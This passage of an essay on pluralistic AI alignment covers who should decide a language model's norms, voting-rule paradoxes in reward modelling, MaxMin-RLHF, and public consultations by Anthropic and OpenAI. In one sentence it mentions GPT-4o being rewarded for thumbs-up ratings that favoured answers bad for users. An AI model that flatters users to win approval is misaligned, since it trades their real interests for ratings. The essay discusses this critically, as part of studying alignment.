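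Raters know local conventions and read the answers closely. Unlike courts, which draw jurors by lot from the public, OpenAI hired its early contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Raters recruited as those contractors were can give evidence about norms, but nobody has authorized them to choose which norms apply.

Users have a good claim to decide how a language model talks to them, since they have to read its answers. Their claim is weaker when an answer affects someone else. A user who wants a false reference letter for his cousin, for example, can't waive the employer's interest in the truth. Users also sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings.

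People who share schools, courts and a health service have reason to decide together how those services should treat them. Gabriel notes that Americans already criticise parole algorithms for departing from their own justice system's ideas of fairness. A national public therefore has a claim that separate users don't. But chatbots operate across borders in a way that courts don't, and a majority can support oppressive practices.

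An elected government can speak for its public. Voters can remove it, its laws bind every company alike, and it can protect people who never use a chatbot. But many governments don't face free elections, and Gabriel denies that controlling a territory is enough to give a ruler authority over how AI is used there. Even an elected government's authority is mainly to make laws publicly, so people can read them and challenge them in court. A government that has a company tune its political line into a model, as the United Arab Emirates reportedly hoped to do, avoids that scrutiny.

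Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the wider group of everyone the system will affect. That includes the employer who would receive the false letter, and small children, who would need somebody else to speak for them. People who never see an answer but are harmed by it have a strong claim, because they can't avoid the harm by switching to another chatbot. But the group needs a limit, because a man who hates the thought of strangers getting advice about divorce is also affected in a sense, and he shouldn't have a say in their divorces. It seems better to count only people whom an answer could harm or deceive, although people also disagree about what causes harm, as the dispute over the widow's fish showed.

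### Dividing satisfaction between two pools

Suppose that everybody with a claim has been heard. Someone must still combine their judgements, and the method is itself a moral choice. In the invented example of the first section, pool A supplied 70% of the comparisons and chose the blunt refusal 80% of the time, while pool B chose it 20% of the time. If we treat these figures as shares of people, four rules give the following results:

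| Rule | Satisfied in pool A | Satisfied in pool B | Satisfied overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise average satisfaction (always blunt) | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Copy the raters' proportions (blunt 62% of the time) | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| Maximise the worse-off pool's share (blunt half the time) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each pool its own habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the model can have only one habit, more data about the raters won't settle which of the first three rules to use. Moving from the first rule to the third lowers satisfaction by 30 points in pool A and raises it by 30 in pool B. Overall satisfaction falls by 12 points because pool A is larger. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a developer values equality between the pools. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) remarks that people often call tuning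 to average preferences "democratic" although it smooths over legitimate differences between groups. Pool B has a particular reason to complain, since it would lose on this question every time.

The veil of ignorance doesn't settle the question either. Among people who don't know which group they will belong to, those who want the best odds would choose the rule that satisfies 62%, while those who want to avoid the worst outcome would choose the even split. Rawls favoured protecting the worst-off, but he was writing about basic liberties and life prospects, where a bad result can ruin a life. A refusal in the wrong tone seldom ruins one. The case for protecting the worse-off group is much stronger when the difference is between usable and useless medical advice.

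Chakraborty and colleagues built the protective rule into a training method, MaxMin-RLHF. It starts with a guess at several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, and retrains each reward model on its own raters. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing. It then tunes a single language model in small steps, each using the reward of the group that the current model serves worst.

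In one test with raters simulated by GPT-4, the resulting model's answers beat the untuned model's 57.5% of the time when judged by the first group's preferences and 60% when judged by the second's. Ordinary tuning with ten times as many raters from the first group as from the second gave 55% and 45%. With equal numbers of raters it gave 56% and 52%, so part of the improvement comes from balance alone. The test used only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a single review could satisfy both. But the two pools in the table disagree about whether a refusal should begin with a flat "no", so no method could have satisfied both with one answer.

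Protecting the worst-off group also makes it very important which groups count. If there were a tiny third pool whose members liked only insulting refusals, which nobody else likes, a strict version of the rule would have the model insult users a third of the time, however small that pool was. Somebody would have to exclude the pool for a reason that doesn't come from the rule.

Giving the model separate habits for each pool avoids these trades. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But splitting up isn't always possible. The model may be unable to tell which pool a user belongs to, or one message may go to people from both, as when a company sends a refusal to a mixed team. A national government may need one system for all its citizens, and Conitzer and colleagues say that adopting two would amount to splitting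 the country. They also warn that separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. And when the dispute is about whether to write the false letter at all, giving each region its own answer doesn't protect an employer in a region that permits it.

### Twenty-three voters and three refusals

With more than two answers, people can disagree about who won even after everyone has voted. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Here the options are the blunt refusal, the indirect one and a brief apology:

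| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Blunt | Indirect | Apology |
| 4 | Blunt | Apology | Indirect |
| 9 | Indirect | Apology | Blunt |
| 4 | Apology | Blunt | Indirect |
| 2 | Apology | Indirect | Blunt |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so the apology wins with 25 points, against 24 for the indirect refusal and 20 for the blunt one. Instant runoff eliminates the apology because it has the fewest first places, and the blunt refusal then beats the indirect one by 12 votes to 11.

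A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the refusals two at a time. The blunt refusal beats the indirect one 12–11, the indirect one beats the apology 13–10, and the apology beats the blunt one 15–8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest win, and the indirect refusal wins overall. Each of the three refusals therefore wins under some respectable rule.

No rule for combining individual preferences is perfect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless one voter is a dictator.

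Developers may choose between such rules without noticing. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers roughly as the Borda count does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. If the developer first reduces the comparisons between each pair of answers to the majority verdict, the reward model instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, each refusal wins one. Trained on the same 23 people's comparisons, the first reward model would rank the apology highest, and the second would rank all the refusals equally.

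Whoever supplies the candidate responses can change the result too. Suppose the list also contains a close paraphrase of the indirect refusal, and voters don't care which version they get. With four options, a first-place ranking is worth three points. Each version of the indirect refusal now scores 35.5, the apology 35 and the blunt refusal 32, so the apology loses even though no voter's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a natural problem for language models, which often produce several paraphrases of one answer.

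Raters who know the rule can also try to exploit it. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would stay at 6. Paid raters have little reason to do this today, but a government or a campaign group would have one if the votes started to matter.

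### Two attempts to ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. They agreed on most matters, but the software found two groups with different opinions on the rest.

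Anthropic chose statements using a score that multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the example of the two pools, "state every refusal openly" would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and so would the opposite statement. The score keeps the smaller group from being outvoted, but it leaves contested norms out of the constitution. The Americans' constitution omitted statements on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, because the two groups disagreed.

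About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Pourdavood notes that a model trained on the public's version showed less bias in tests than one trained on the company's. The exercise also influenced Claude's constitution, to which Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights. But all the participants lived in the United States, so they couldn't speak for Claude's users elsewhere.

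OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, rather than voting on principles. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

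The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which likely influenced how it applied the rules, so some of its agreement with people may reflect that training rather than the Spec. Participants didn't read the Spec, and OpenAI didn't show them the changes it drew from their answers.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that the model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI turned this down because it thought it could lead to large-scale targeting. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done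 more research and product work.

OpenAI had a fair reason to refuse the tailored political content, since somebody ranking four answers to one prompt isn't thinking about what a million such answers would do to an election. Still, the survey was a consultation, and the company kept the power to decide. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to many values hides an approach that follows one. OpenAI's survey is better than that, because the company published the data and admitted that it had set some requests aside, but participants had no way to appeal.

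OpenAI's researchers later turned the participants' comments into criteria for judging answers. The full dataset in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up study, the full criteria matched the crowd's preferences better than those of individuals. Their scores put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, but picked the answer an individual preferred only a little over 60% of the time.

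One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Participants' criteria included explaining the Islamic context and pointing out patriarchal power. The short version of the criteria omits the Islamic context and asks for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. OpenAI doesn't name Senegal among the countries participants came from.

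### The wives whom nobody asked

Adding Senegalese raters would help, but it would also raise the question of which Senegalese to choose. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* In the 1980s the French government quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country, partly out of respect for their culture, but officials had mistaken the husbands' view for the whole culture's. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said polygamy was barely tolerable in the African countries they had left and unbearable in cramped French flats.

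Okin argued that the people who speak for a group tend to be its older men, and that many cultural customs concern marriage, sex and the home, where men often hold power over women. A policy that defers to "the culture" can therefore give some members more power over others. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take a full part in any negotiation over a group's rights.

Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of rights for minority cultures, had already distinguished external protections from internal restrictions. External protections, which he defends, shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, for example by guaranteeing schooling in its language. Internal restrictions, which he generally opposes, let a group limit its own members' freedom in the name of tradition. Okin objected that this test mainly covers formal rights and misses control inside the family. Kymlicka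 replied that domestic oppression does count as an internal restriction, and that feminists and multiculturalists should be allies because both object to treating one group's way of life as the neutral standard.

Under Kymlicka's distinction, Farsi speakers can reasonably ask that a model not force English bluntness on them, which would be an external protection. Their community has no similar right to have the model press a Farsi speaker to obey her relatives. Okin's objection matters even more for chatbots than for laws, because people consult chatbots privately about those relatives. A model that overrides personal preferences in favour of a national custom, as several did in the tests of guests and shared dishes, could add to the pressure on a young woman to give way.

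Some of Okin's critics replied that she, too, was speaking for women without consulting them, and that many women value traditions that outsiders consider oppressive. That is a good reason to ask women what they want rather than assume that every dissenter wants what a liberal in California wants.

Treating a state as the voice of a culture can misrepresent the people who live there. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates, for example, are foreign citizens, so their conventions and the government's can differ widely. Developers could recruit extra raters from groups that the majority tends to outvote, and report their judgements separately. They could also form groups after collecting the judgements, as MaxMin-RLHF does, so that a Filipino and an American who both prefer plain speech end up together. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this option alongside the simpler one of sorting people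 by country in advance. Grouping people by their judgements avoids assuming that nationality indicates values, but a group too small for the method to detect is still absorbed into a larger one.

### Leaving it to the user

Letting every user choose is the obvious way to protect an internal minority. In the example of the two pools, separate regional habits leave a fifth of each region with the wrong kind of refusal. A setting for "tell me plainly" or "put it gently" could satisfy all of them. This is probably the fairest arrangement for manners.

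The setting works only for people who use it. Suppose the model is blunt by default and a quarter of the dissatisfied users change the setting. Satisfaction rises from 80% to 85% in pool A and from 20% to 40% in pool B, so most of pool B still gets refusals it dislikes. With a suitable default for each pool, the same share of users changing the setting would bring both pools to 85%, but somebody must still choose those defaults.

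The company also writes the list of options. If it offers "friendly", "professional" and "witty", a user who wants a model to explain before it refuses can't select that. She can type an instruction, but only if she knows that the model's manner can be changed and can describe the one she prefers. Her family may also limit her choice, because a husband or brother may have set up the account and be able to read her conversations.

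These are reasons to improve the settings and to test the defaults on the people they suit least. They don't weaken a user's claim to decide how a machine speaks to her. But the employer who would rely on the false letter has no say in how the man who wants it adjusts his chatbot.
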